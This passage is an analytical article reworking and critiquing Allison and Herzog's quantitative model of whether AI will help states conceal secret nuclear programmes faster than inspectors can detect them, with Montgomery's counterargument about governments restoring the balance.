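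120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

where *g* is the growth rate. In the slow scenario *g* is 0.23 a year, which Allison and Herzog match to the spread of technologies such as 3D printing, with a doubling time of about three years. The medium scenario uses 0.33, based partly on the 25 months between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models. The fast scenario uses 1.19, based on estimates that some AI capabilities double every seven months.

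Detection improves in steps, because governments have tended to make big improvements only after a crisis. With ordinary investment, it rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, reaching 59. With large investment, which Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot", it rises by 12 points in year 1 and 10 points in each of years 3 and 6, reaching 82.

The gap then determines the chance that other countries detect a secret attempt:

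0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

(This equation is correct, but an earlier one in the article has a sign reversed, which would make detection more likely as concealment improved.) The chance of detection is 89% when concealment is five points behind and 21% when it is five points ahead. It never falls below 10%, because a leak or a lucky discovery is always possible. Large investment also makes the change steeper, raising the coefficient from 0.4 to 0.6.

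The last factor is how often states try. Allison and Herzog assume a 5% chance of a new secret attempt each year, roughly what you would get if ten technologically advanced states each had a 0.5% chance. They also compare this with the historical record. Leaving out Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began before 1991, gives two cases in 34 years, or about 6% a year. Counting Libya's purchases as a third new effort would raise this to about 9%. These figures include only discovered attempts, so the true rate must be higher if any went unnoticed.

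The slow scenario can be worked out by hand. Detection's score is 55 from year 3, so concealment takes the lead when its score reaches 55. That happens when 5e^(−0.23*t*) equals 120 ÷ 55 − 1, or about 1.18, which gives *t* = 6.27 years. Detection rises to 59 in year 7, but concealment has reached 60 by then and stays ahead.

Before year 6.27 almost every attempt is detected, and afterwards the chance of escaping notice soon approaches 90%. Multiplying the 5% yearly rate of attempts by 90% gives 0.045 undetected attempts a year. Over the remaining 3.73 years, that adds up to 0.17 undetected attempts, the same as Allison and Herzog's published result. This calculation treats the change at year 6.27 as sudden rather than gradual, but the errors before and after that point roughly cancel.

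The same shortcut works almost as well for the other scenarios with a constant rate of attempts:

| AI progress | Investment in detection | Concealment takes the lead (year) | Undetected attempts in ten years, by the shortcut | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Ordinary | 6.27 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Medium | Ordinary | 4.37 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Fast | Ordinary | 1.07 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Slow | Large | Not within ten years | 0.00 | 0.00 |
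| Medium | Large | 7.21 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Fast | Large | 1.41 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

An expected 0.40 undetected attempts over the decade means about a one in three chance of at least one. Large investment almost eliminates the risk in the slow scenario and halves it in the medium one, but barely reduces it in the fast one, because there it delays the crossover by only four months.

Allison and Herzog also consider what happens if a large advantage for concealment encourages more states to try. In this version, the rate of attempts rises toward four times its original level as the advantage grows. The slow scenario does not change, but in the fast scenario the expected number of undetected attempts rises from 0.40 to 1.44, or 0.90 with large investment. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is then 76%, or 59% with large investment.

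### How much depends on the assumptions

With a constant rate of attempts, the results depend almost entirely on the crossover date, when concealment overtakes detection. Each year's delay removes 0.045 expected attempts, and no scenario can produce more than 0.45. The date depends on scores and growth rates that nobody has measured. If detection started at 60 instead of 50, concealment would overtake it in the slow scenario at about year 8.3, and the expected number of attempts would fall from 0.17 to about 0.08.

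Allison and Herzog describe their model as a heuristic meant to clarify what is at stake rather than to make predictions, and they provide an online version so that readers can try other assumptions. In the model, most improvements in detection come too late to help if concealment is advancing quickly, which is why delay is dangerous.

The growth rates are the weakest part because they come from general progress in AI and manufacturing, not from any measurement of how much these technologies help a nuclear programme. An improvement in a model's mathematical ability, for example, does not make an enrichment plant harder to detect by the same proportion. Ian Stewart, a specialist at the James Martin Center, goes further and argues that AI will not help states build weapons they could not otherwise build, according to Global Security Review. He may be underestimating future models, but it is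 still unproven that AI helps nuclear programmes.

In the fast scenario, concealment should have overtaken detection in 2026. AI has improved quickly since 2025, but nothing public suggests that a secret enrichment plant is now more likely to escape notice than to be found. This isn't much of a test, because a successful secret programme would also leave no public sign, and the model predicts only one attempt every 20 years. But it does illustrate how much faster AI could improve than the ability to hide factories.

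The model also assumes that only concealment benefits from faster AI. Detection rises by the same number of points at the same dates in all three scenarios. If detection instead followed the same S-curve as concealment, from its higher starting point, concealment would catch up but never take the lead, and the expected number in the fast scenario would be about 0.13 instead of 0.40. That assumption is too generous to inspectors, who adopt AI slowly, but assuming they gain nothing from faster AI is too pessimistic.

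Other assumptions may make the risk look too small. With detection 30 points ahead, the formula gives a secret attempt made today less than a one in 100,000 chance of escaping notice. Allison and Herzog chose the formula's steepness to match an IAEA goal of detecting about 90% of significant diversions, but the formula gives 90% only when detection leads by about five points. Iraq's secret programme before 1991 is hard to reconcile with near-perfect detection. If the true chance of escaping notice today is 10%, the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years would be 0.05 even if AI changed nothing.

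The ten-year limit makes large investment look better than it is. In the slow scenario, concealment would overtake detection about four months after the decade ends, unless governments improved detection again. A single burst of spending would therefore delay that outcome, which may be very valuable, but would not prevent it.

Some of the article's policy conclusions also need care. The article says that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fast scenarios, but its own formula gives a reduction of about 6%. It also says that when concealment is growing steeply, bringing an improvement forward by two years helps more than doubling its size. This holds in the fast scenario but not in the medium one, where introducing the first 5-point improvement in year 1 instead of year 3 would not change the crossover, while doubling the improvement would delay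 it by six months.

The highest figure, 1.44, depends more on politics than on AI, because it assumes that states would attempt breakout up to four times as often once they thought they could hide. Most states that could build a bomb have other reasons not to, and any government would find it hard to know that concealment has become easy. A state that wrongly believed it could hide might still try, and others would then probably discover its programme, which could lead to war.

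### Would governments restore the balance?

Montgomery expects AI and other new technologies to have little net effect on proliferation. He thinks proliferators and those trying to stop them tend to respond to each other in ways that limit how far either side can get ahead, a pattern the political scientist Robert Jervis called "quasi-homeostasis". If AI made secret programmes easier, governments might tighten their controls, as they did after discovering Iraq's secret programme and the Khan network. The very slow spread of nuclear weapons over 80 years supports this view.

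Montgomery points out that AI helps both sides. It might help a state develop centrifuge parts and help an analyst identify the factory that makes them. Private researchers have used satellite images to find new missile fields in China, but the images also show proliferators which kinds of building attract attention.

Allison and Herzog accept that governments respond, but think they respond too late. Their model barely allows for Montgomery's view, because it assumes that detection improves on fixed dates, however far behind it falls. If governments noticed they had lost the lead and regained it within two years, the shortcut would give about 0.09 undetected attempts per episode, whether AI progress was slow or fast. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long governments would take to respond.

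History suggests that governments do respond, as Montgomery argues, but late, as Allison and Herzog argue. A delay of several years mattered less when new technology spread slowly and a secret programme took decades. It could matter more if AI sped up both.

Another problem for the stable-balance view is that past improvements followed the discovery of a secret programme, so they depended on detection sometimes working. If AI reduced the chance of detection to 10% and states made one attempt every 20 years, a discovery would come only about once in 200 years, and governments waiting for a crisis might never learn that they had fallen behind.

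Allison and Herzog suggest that governments and companies regularly test new routes to proliferation and use the results to improve detection. One team could use AI to invent a history for an imaginary plant, with orders, staff and satellite images, while another team tried to expose it. These exercises would never copy a real programme perfectly, but repeating them each year would show whether concealment was improving faster than detection.
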